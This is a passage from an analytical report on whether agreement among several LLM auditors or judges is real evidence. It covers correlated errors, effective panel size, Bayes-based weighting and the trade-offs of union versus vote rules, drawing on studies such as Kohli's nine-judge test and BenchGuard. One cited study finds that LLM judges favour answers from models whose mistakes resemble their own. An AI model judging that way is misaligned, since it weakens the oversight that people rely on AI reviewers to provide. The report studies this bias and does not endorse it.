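| Gemini 2.5 Flash: two runs | 55.1% | 88 |
| Claude, fresh session, and Claude, original conversation | 59.9% | 180 |
| Claude, fresh session, and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 258 |
| Claude, fresh session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 267 |

Two runs of the same model share 52 to 62% of their combined findings, while runs of different models share 37 to 46%. Changing the model lowers the overlap, but moving Claude from the original conversation to a fresh session does not. Still, most of the disagreement between Claude and GPT-5.4 would have appeared without a second model, because two fresh Claude sessions differ on nearly half of their combined findings.

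Song describes the gap between models as descriptive support for the idea that they have different blind spots, not as a test of it. The 258 pairs reuse the same thirty artifacts, so they carry much less information than 258 independent comparisons would. In these comparisons, GPT-5.4 and Flash also saw the original request, while Claude in a fresh session did not.

Different detection rates could produce part of the gap. An average GPT-5.4 review found 38.4% of the planted errors and an average fresh Claude review found 27.1%. Even if GPT-5.4 found every error that Claude did, their overlap in planted errors would be only about 71%. Claude's three fresh-session runs were also uneven, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors across all the artifacts. The overlap in planted errors between the best and worst runs cannot exceed 29/56, or 52%, so Claude's overlap with itself may be unusually low.

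If the automatic matcher missed correct findings in Claude's English reviews, it probably lowered Claude's overlap with GPT-5.4. It may also have lowered the overlap between Claude's own runs, so the effect on the gap between the two is unclear.

Because Song planted 150 errors, one can also count those that neither reviewer found, which is impossible with an open-ended list of findings. In the first run, where both models saw only the artifacts, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, and both missed the same 65. Jaccard overlap is 35/85, or 41%. Treating each planted error as an item that a reviewer either finds or misses gives a kappa of 0.31, which excludes the reviewers' other findings.

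### Five planted defects and four developers

Agreement was much higher in a test in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*. Its author planted five defects in a made-up specification for a pipeline that sorts incoming requests. The specification had four files and about 114 lines. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI audited it three times with the same checklist. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five defects in every run, Claude Opus 4.8 found all five in two runs and four in the other, and Grok 4.3 found four in every run.

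The study counts a defect as confirmed for a model if at least two of its three runs found it. The table gives the overlap between the two models' confirmed defects, and kappa for the categories they assigned to defects they both found.

| Models | Jaccard overlap | Kappa on category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
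| GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Each departure from 1.00 comes from a single defect. Grok missed an outdated reference to a ticketing system in all three runs, and Claude put one defect in a different category from the other models. With only five defects, one different label lowers kappa from 1.00 to 0.76. The same paper's kappa of 0.46 for severity labels is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.01 (almost no agreement) to 0.81 (very high agreement).

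The scoring also makes the models look more alike. The result under the two-out-of-three rule doesn't show that Claude missed a mismatch between field names in two files in one run. The overlap leaves out spurious findings, which averaged 1.33 per run for Claude and zero for Gemini. According to the paper, though, these generally pointed to real inconsistencies that nobody had planted.

The main reason for the high overlap, however, is that the defects were easy to find. The specification was short enough to read at once, and the checklist named the kinds of inconsistency to look for. It also had about 44 planted defects per thousand lines, compared with the 7 per thousand that repeated audits had found in the real system it imitates. When auditors find nearly everything, their lists have to overlap. If two auditors find defects independently with probabilities p_A and p_B, and all defects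 are equally hard, their expected overlap is roughly

J = p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B − p_A p_B)

With both probabilities at 0.95 this is 0.90, and with both at 0.3 it is only 0.18.

The four models confirmed 19 of a possible 20 detections (95%), and their six pairwise overlaps average 0.90, which is what the formula gives for unrelated auditors with that detection rate. Kappa for detection is likewise 0 between GPT-5.5 and Grok, because GPT-5.5 found every defect and its results therefore can't vary with Grok's. For two models that both found all five defects, kappa is undefined (0/0). The test shows that models from different developers can all find these defects, but not whether they would agree about harder ones.

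Song's errors were harder to find, and this time the overlap was well above chance. Two independent reviewers that found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors would be expected to overlap by about 25%, but Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 41%. That was still less than half the overlap among the four models. Some of the excess over chance may reflect errors that are easy for any reviewer to spot.

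## When agreement is evidence that a finding is right

In Song's experiment, the planted errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 found had more in common than those two unrelated reviewers would have found. All of these shared findings were correct, because the comparison included only findings that matched a planted error. In a real audit, nobody knows which findings are correct, and two models can share a false one. How much agreement adds to a finding's credibility therefore depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

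### Condorcet's argument

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out what a jury gains by voting. Suppose three auditors each judge whether a reported defect is real, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three auditors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such auditors the figure is 90%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Voting lowers accuracy when the auditors are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. An auditor with a good average can still fall below 50% on one kind of defect, and voting then makes accuracy on that kind worse.

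The formula assumes independence when it multiplies probabilities. Using 0.7 × 0.7 as the chance that two auditors are both right assumes that the second is right 70% of the time whether or not the first is. Suppose three auditors answer the same ten questions and each gets three wrong. If they all miss the same three, the majority gets seven right, no more than each auditor alone. If no two of them miss the same question, the majority gets all ten right. But if A misses questions 1, 2 and 3, B misses 1, 2 and 4, and C misses 3, 4 and 5, the majority is wrong on the first four questions and gets only six right, one fewer than each auditor alone.

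### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure of dependence is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists of errors in which 1 marks a wrong answer and 0 a right one. If p_A and p_B are the two models' error rates and p_AB is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each gets 30 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9, so the correlation between their errors (φ) is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.52.

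Phi doesn't account for which wrong answers the models gave. Another measure is how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On four-option questions, models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. This measure is uninformative for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong answers always match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For one question, the chance that the two models would pick the same option is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options o, and the observed agreement c_obs is the average of this over all questions. The agreement expected from unrelated models is

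c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1 / (m − 1))

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and m is the number of options in a question. CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If a model returns only an answer, that answer gets probability 1. In the example, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. The table compares two versions of the example that differ only in the models' choices on the 20 questions that both got wrong.

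| Measure | Same wrong option on 15 of the 20 | Same wrong option on none |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 75% | 0% |
| CAPA | 0.48 | 0.17 |

All three measures require known answers. In an open-ended audit, the closest equivalent of a shared wrong answer is a false finding that two auditors report, so someone has to check which findings are false before measuring how often auditors share them.

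### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlation between errors can be converted into an effective number of votes. Suppose each of k votes has the same variance σ² and each pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Survey statisticians know this as Kish's formula. They use it because interviewing ten members of one household yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. For nine models with an average correlation r of 0.391, m is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding models at the same correlation soon adds little, because m cannot exceed 1/r.

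| Models in the panel (r = 0.391) | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 2.4 |
| no limit | 2.6 |

A panel's effective size describes how much its average error varies, but two panels with the same effective size can be right at very different rates.

### Nine judges on labelling tasks

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and says whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and their most common label counts as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items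 from each dataset, drawing equally from those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses.

To estimate what independent models would achieve, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another at each of three levels of difficulty. Kohli then ran a simulation that drew each model's vote separately from those rates and took the majority.

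| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi between models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points below the prediction for independent votes. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, except for one unstable method that helped on RewardBench but hurt on AlphaNLI.

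The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In the published counts, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. If each model had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have chosen the same one on about 1 in 256 items.

Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. The odds that the majority was right were about 2.6 to 1 overall and 10 to 1 on unanimous items. Agreement among all nine models therefore improved the odds about fourfold. If the models had been independent, it would have improved them by a factor of nearly two thousand.

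Changing the set-up hardly affected the result. The effective number of votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 with reworded instructions, labels in reverse order or a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different developers did not help much either. The average phi was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60.

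Some items may be hard for everyone, which would make errors coincide even if the models had no flaw in common. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, and mean phi fell to 0.06. The test measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, but an item can be easy for people and hard for models, so it probably doesn't remove the effect of difficulty completely. On contentious items, the models may also share a defensible reading that differs from the human majority's. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

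In these tasks, every model must choose one of two or three labels. A defect search has no list of options, so unrelated mistakes are less likely to coincide, and Kohli acknowledges that the correlation may differ in code review. Several of the models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and no one has published the same measurement for current models searching for defects.

A larger panel gave a similar result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes for 32 models on the same three language datasets, using the same error-based method. It also shows that the count depends on what the panel is for. For reproducing the spread of human answers instead of the most common one, the same 32 models are worth as much as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. By a measure of how varied the models' deviations from human answers are,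 they are worth 4.2 to 6.5. Anyone who quotes an effective panel size should therefore say which of these it measures.

### Better models share more of their mistakes

Stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors they still make seem to overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer matched more often, as did models with the same architecture, and more accurate models matched more often even after allowing for these factors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one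 from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Wrong answer keys could produce part of this pattern. If a question's listed answer is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". A benchmark auditor would want to check these questions, but neither leaderboard study establishes how many there are.

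More recent models show similar dependence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had a mean error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. By Kish's formula, a panel with a correlation of 0.42 is equivalent to at most 2.4 independent votes, however many models it includes. Open-weight models were less accurate, and their errors were less correlated with each other. They shared fewer errors with the leading models than models within either group shared with each other. The experiment does not identify the cause.

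Similarity also affects how a model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the marked model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version. A model that reads another auditor's finding and approves it therefore provides weaker support than one that reports the same defect without having seen the finding.

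### Confident consensus that was wrong

Auditors often run one model several times and trust the findings that recur. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this kind of agreement with 53 students, who each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

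The model's overall error rate was 52%, so high agreement lowered the chance of error by only about 4 points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which agreed with itself less often, high agreement lowered the chance of error from 48% to 36%. Agreement was therefore a less useful signal for the more consistent model.

The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody logged the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, also notes this limitation. Ding repeated part of the comparison using a single prompt and recording the model versions. Each model was right 48% of the time on 48 questions, but GPT-4.1 again gave its most common answer more often, in 89% of samples compared with 82% for mini.

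Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions. Repeated runs with the options in one fixed order would not have revealed this. In an audit, the order of the files or the wording of the checklist could have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this on defect lists.

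Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected given the options each model tended to pick. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. The samples are small, and some of the shared errors may be faults in the benchmark. For example, all four models answered D to one question whose listed answer is B.

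### The case for panels

Supporters of panels argue that a panel is cheaper than one large model, less biased towards any one developer's output, and safer when nobody knows which model is best. This argument doesn't require the nine votes to be independent. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made it in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, using a panel of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The models judged whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table gives each judge's kappa with human judges. The averages for the three panel members are calculated here from the published values.

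| Questions from | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at about a seventh of the cost. It also beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on each set. It beat its best member by 0.014 on one set and 0.004 on another, but on HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline here because it tended to overthink a simple matching task. A prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

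Whether to compare a panel with its average member or its best member depends on whether the team has labelled examples. Without them, a team cannot tell which model is best, and a model picked at random will do about as well as the average. A panel then protects the team from a poor choice. Verga and colleagues stress that no single judge was best everywhere, and the same holds for Kohli's data, where Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI. A team with labelled examples should compare the panel with its best member. On SNLI, such a team would have lost 6.5 points by voting instead of using the best model.

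The most accurate models do not necessarily make the best panel. When Li and colleagues replaced one or two members of a panel of top models with weaker models that made different mistakes, they could always find a swap that improved the panel's accuracy, with gains of up to 2.7 points. They chose the swaps on the same items they used to measure the gain, so the improvement on new items may be smaller.

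In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) has several separately trained models each solve a reasoning problem once, then selects the answer that most of them reach. Liu reports that this can select correct answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. Agreement between different models should be stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one model, because reruns tend to repeat the same mistakes. Agreement should also be stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Models that make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will rarely reach the same number, whereas any two models that mislabel a yes-or-no item will give the same answer.

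An auditor can make many different false complaints about a program, so two auditors are unlikely to make the same one by chance. When they do report the same false defect, something in the artifact or the prompt has probably misled both.

### Two unanimous findings

The false report of SQL injection that Tal and colleagues saw in all 25 runs seems to be an example of this. The application pastes a username from a web request straight into a query, which is how SQL injections usually begin, but the function that receives the query, `dbQuery`, only prints it.

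The 25 reports amount to far fewer than 25 independent opinions, since they all came from Claude models with the same prompt. But a model from another developer might well have reported the same thing, because the query looks like a textbook example of injection. A reader who opens `dbQuery` can tell in a few seconds whether the finding is right. The other unanimous injection report is probably right, because that code inserts an identifier into a command that deletes records and sends the command to a real database.

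Five models from three developers reported that a BIXBench solution drops samples KL3 and WL3, so this finding had broader support. But these models also shared BenchGuard's prompt, which includes a check for whether the reference solution drops data, so all five were looking for this kind of fault. The experts who left the finding out of their revisions may have had a reason. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew of a methodological reason for removing the samples, and they call the finding a strong possible inconsistency, not a confirmed defect.

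The finding is probably right, but mainly because of what the files contain. One line removes two named samples, but the question asks about all genes whose activity differs significantly between two groups, and nothing in it would lead a solver to remove any samples. Both facts can be checked without trusting a model. To confirm the defect, someone would have to run the analysis with and without the two samples and see whether the answer changes, or ask the benchmark's creators whether a competent solver should have known to exclude them. Tu and colleagues propose either documenting the removal or keeping all the samples.

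### What a second report should change

Bayes' rule shows how far a second report should move a reader. Suppose auditor A has reported a defect, and then auditor B reports it too without having seen A's list. The odds that the defect is real change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of A's real findings that B also reports) / (share of A's false findings that B also reports)

Suppose half of A's findings are real, so the odds that any one of them is real are 1 to 1 before considering B's report. Suppose B also reports 60% of the real ones. The odds that a finding reported by both is real then depend on how often B also reports A's false findings.

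| Share of A's false findings that B repeats | Chance the finding is real if B reports it | Chance if B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

B's report is strong evidence in the top row but worthless in the bottom row, where A and B agree on the most findings. A high overlap between two lists can therefore mean that the second list adds little. The middle rows also show that B's failure to report a finding is weak evidence against it. In BenchGuard's audit of ScienceAgentBench with agents' programs, only Claude Opus 4.6 reported the contaminated test data in task 78, and the benchmark's creators confirmed the finding.

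A team can estimate both shares for its own auditors by having a person check a random sample of A's findings, then counting how many of the real ones and how many of the false ones B also reported. The shares will probably differ between kinds of finding. Two models may rarely make the same false claim about a wrong file name but often make the same false claim about an injection, so one figure for the whole audit could be misleading.

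Without such an estimate, agreement is a reasonable guide to which findings to check first, but a poor reason to skip the check. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) explains that generating many candidate answers works well in mathematics and programming because a program can test each one and discard those that are wrong. Where no such test exists, people have to select by agreement or confidence, which come from the same models that produced the answers.

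A reader can test most defects in code and benchmarks by opening the cited file, running the failing input or recomputing the number. These checks can go wrong too, but not merely because two models learned the same habit. A reader who has seen that `dbQuery` only prints its input should disregard the 25 reports, and should do the same if there were 250.

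## Combining the lists: what unions and votes gain and cost

After several auditors examine an artifact, their lists of findings have to be combined. The union rule keeps every finding that any auditor reported. A vote rule keeps only the findings that at least a set number of auditors reported, such as three out of five. Alternatively, another model can merge the lists, removing duplicates and any findings it considers wrong.

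A union keeps every finding, so its recall is at least as high as that of its best member, but it also keeps every auditor's false alarms. A vote removes both the false alarms and the real defects that only one auditor reported. A merging model follows no fixed rule. It may keep a lone finding that looks right and reject a false one that several auditors share, or it may do the opposite.

In the toy audit at the start, the artifact had ten defects, and auditors A and B had four real findings in common. If none of their false findings match, the rules give these results:

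| List | Findings | Real | Recall | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B alone | 14 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Union | 18 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Vote (both must report) | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

F2 gives more weight to recall and F0.5 gives more to precision. The vote has the best F0.5, A alone has the best F1, and the union has the best F2. Whether combining lists helps or hurts therefore depends on the score used.

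A simple condition shows when a longer list improves F1. If each real finding matches a different defect, F1 equals twice the number of real findings divided by the sum of all findings and all known defects. Suppose a second auditor adds m new findings, of which d are real. F1 then rises only if

d / m > F1 / 2

B adds ten findings to A's list, and three of them are real. Added findings raise F1 only if the share that are real is more than half the current F1. Here the share is 30%, slightly less than half of A's F1 of 67%, so F1 falls even though the combined list includes three more real defects. For an auditor with an F1 of 15%, added findings would raise F1 if more than 7.5% of them were real. Unions therefore tend to raise F1 on hard audits and lower it on easy ones.

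For votes, suppose that each of k auditors finds a defect with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least t of them report it is

Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from t to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j auditors from k. With five auditors and p = 0.4, at least one reports the defect 92% of the time, at least two do so 66% of the time, and at least three only 32% of the time. The majority vote is thus worse at finding this defect than a single auditor. Condorcet's argument predicts this, because each auditor is more likely to miss the defect than to find it.

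Matching errors also affect unions and votes differently. If a matcher fails to match two findings of the same defect, a union lists the defect twice, which wastes a little of the reader's time. Under a vote, each finding appears to come from only one model, so the defect is dropped from the list.

Votes have a similar weakness when models write code. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) pooled programs from ten small open-weight models. The pool solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. But choosing the programs most similar to the others often meant choosing a mistake that several models had made, which the paper calls a "popularity trap". Choosing a varied set of programs instead achieved up to 95% of the pool's potential. This works for code because tests can then identify a correct program, but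 few audit findings come with a ready-made test.

### BenchGuard's five models

Tu and colleagues counted how many of the 24 expert-identified issues in BIXBench BenchGuard's five backends found under each rule. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many exact matches to expect from independent models with the same individual recalls.

| Rule | Exact matches | Exact or partial matches | Exact matches if independent |
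|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23 (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | – |
| Union of five models | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| At least two models | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| At least three models | 11 | 21 | 9 |

The majority vote finds 11 issues by exact matches, fewer than Opus alone and about the same as the average model (10.6). It loses five issues that only one model identified and four that only two identified. The union finds seven more issues than Opus, but fewer than it would if the models were independent, because they tended to find the same issues.

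If partial matches count, the union of all five models has no advantage over Flash alone. Both found 23 of the 24 issues, but Flash cost $0.53 and the union cost $14.38. Paying for the other four models only makes sense if the reader needs exact findings.

The union also produces 383 findings, compared with 66 from Opus. That is 317 more findings for seven more issues, or about 45 per issue. The true number of extra findings per real defect is lower, because the 383 include duplicates and some of the unmatched findings are probably real defects.

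The published percentages allow a rough comparison of quality on the 17 revised tasks, where 12 of Opus's 31 findings (39%) were exact matches, compared with 51 of the 163 findings in the pooled list (31%). The 51 matches cover only 20 issues, so removing duplicates would reduce them to 20. It would also shorten the rest of the list, but nobody has counted by how much.

Much less is known about the vote's precision. Tu and colleagues counted votes by comparing each model's findings with the experts' list of issues, which a real audit would not have. A team would need to match the models' findings with one another instead. Some false findings would then also get two or three votes, but the published figures do not show how many.

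The results on ScienceAgentBench are similar, although its reference set came from BenchGuard's own findings. When the auditors also saw an agent's program, Opus exactly matched 11 of the 12 confirmed defects and the union matched all 12. The published results for each defect imply that a majority vote would have matched 10. It would have missed the contaminated test data, which only Opus identified, and the column mismatch, which only two models identified exactly.

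A union can also protect a team against one model's bad result. On BIXBench, summaries of an agent's work helped Flash and hurt Opus, but the union only went from 20 exact matches to 21.

### What BenchGuard leaves untested

The five-model audit used five calls per task, while the Opus audit used one. BenchGuard does not compare the five-model audit with five runs of a single model. Some of the seven extra issues may therefore come from the additional calls rather than from the mix of models, since repeated runs of one model also find more than a single run does. A team could run Opus twice or Flash 27 times for the price of the five-model audit.

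A fair comparison would need a setting that lets one model's findings vary, since another run at temperature 0 might largely repeat the first.

Another result makes the five-model union look less necessary. Tu and colleagues turned their method into a skill (a set of instructions that a coding agent can load) and ran it in Codex and Claude Code. The table compares exact matches.

| Auditor | BIXBench (24 issues) | ScienceAgentBench (12 defects) |
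|---|---|---|
| Codex with the skill | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Code with the skill | 14 | 10 |
| Best single backend, one call per task | 13 | 10 |
| Union of five backends, one call each per task | 20 | 11 |

On BIXBench, a single Codex agent matched as many issues exactly as the union did (83.3%). The effort wasn't equal, because an agent can explore the benchmark's files over many steps, but the result shows that a better harness may help as much as adding four models. On ScienceAgentBench, however, the Codex agent found only 7 of the 12 defects. The union did well on both benchmarks, while someone choosing one agent in advance could easily have picked the weaker one for their benchmark.

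### A second model or a second run

Song compared adding a second model with running the same model again. Each pair in the table consists of two fresh reviews based only on the artifact, so every pair uses the same number of calls. One of GPT-5.4's second-run reviews failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one artifact and its five planted errors.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors matched | Recall |
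|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0; p = .006, adjusted for three comparisons). It beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3; adjusted p = .184). The results therefore don't establish that a mixed pair is better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the stronger model, though a moderate advantage remains possible.

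Adding a GPT-5.4 review to a Claude review gains more than adding a second Claude review, partly because GPT-5.4 has higher recall. The second Claude review matched 8 errors that the first had missed, while the GPT-5.4 review, which matched more errors on its own, added 29.

Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped more than independent reviewers would, which made their union smaller. Independent reviewers with the same recalls, 56 and 64 of the 150 errors, would be expected to find

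150 × [1 − (1 − 56/150)(1 − 64/150)] ≈ 96

errors, 11 more than Claude and GPT-5.4 found together. Any two reviewers who each miss something different will find more together than either does alone, so a larger union doesn't prove that they have independent blind spots. A third model added even less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro included, the total rose from 85 to 87.

The size of the gain depends on which runs are paired. Across the available runs, mixed pairs matched 67 to 85 errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched 45 to 64. Even the lowest mixed total was above the highest Claude total, but the main comparison uses the mixed pair with the highest total. The pairs also reuse the same few runs, so they are not independent confirmations.

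All these totals depend on Song's unaudited keyword matcher, which may be biased against Claude's English reviews. The totals also leave out false alarms. On average, 31.5% of the findings in a fresh Claude review and 27.5% in a corresponding GPT-5.4 review matched a planted error, so a reader of the combined list would have many unmatched findings to check.

Song found almost no difference in a reanalysis of older published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which models from early 2024 judged whether model-written answers contained errors. On 649 faulty answers, recall was 0.5 percentage points higher for a mixed pair than for two reviews by the model that had written the answers, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. False alarms rose or fell along with recall in each part of the data, so some of the differences may come from how strict the reviewers were. The task and models are too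 different for this to settle the question, and Song treats it as neither a replication nor a contradiction.

Comparing results from unequal numbers of reviews can exaggerate the benefit of a second model. In another of Song's tests, reviewers checked analyses of twelve news articles that contained 43 known errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 37 errors, and GPT-5.4 alone found 33. But the combined result pools six reviews of each article, while the GPT-5.4 result pools three. With three more reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 alone might have found as many errors as the two models together.

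### Four studies of code review

Studies of code review seem to disagree about whether more reviews help. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports that adding a second model lowers F1, while *SWR-Bench* reports that merging several reviews raises it. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models rarely made the same valid comment. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) concludes from one software team's records that a single model misses many defects that others catch. The studies used different artifacts and reference sets.

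| Study | Artifacts | Reference set | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bigger Isn't Always Better* | 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes | Planted bugs, and the places that the real fixes changed | F1 falls from 0.365 to between 0.304 and 0.333 with a second model |
| *SWR-Bench* | 1,000 pull requests, half of them with no known issue | Issues that human reviewers raised | F1 rises from 15.3% to 21.9% with ten merged reviews |
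| Zhang and colleagues | 200 pull requests | 1,505 verified comments, about three quarters of them from models | 11 comments found by three models |
| Stone | 18 code reviews from one team | 154 confirmed issues, nearly all from the reviewers themselves | 87 issues found by only one model |

### A union that lost recall

In the negative result from *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered recall from 0.293 to 0.226 and raised precision from 0.486 to 0.627. With the same scoring, recall could not have fallen, because the paper defines its union as every finding that either model reported, which includes all of Haiku's correct findings.

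A change in scoring would explain these numbers. Haiku has 92 correct findings in the study's main results, but its results by programming language add up to only 61 correct and 29 false ones, perhaps because they leave out the uncertain cases that a language model judged. These smaller counts give Haiku a recall of 0.17, a precision of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.28. If the study also scored the unions this way, adding any of the four second models raised recall and F1 above Haiku's own. This explanation is a reconstruction from the published figures, but it fits all four pairs. Whether or not it is correct, the study is not good evidence that unions hurt results.

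### Recall, F1 and merging

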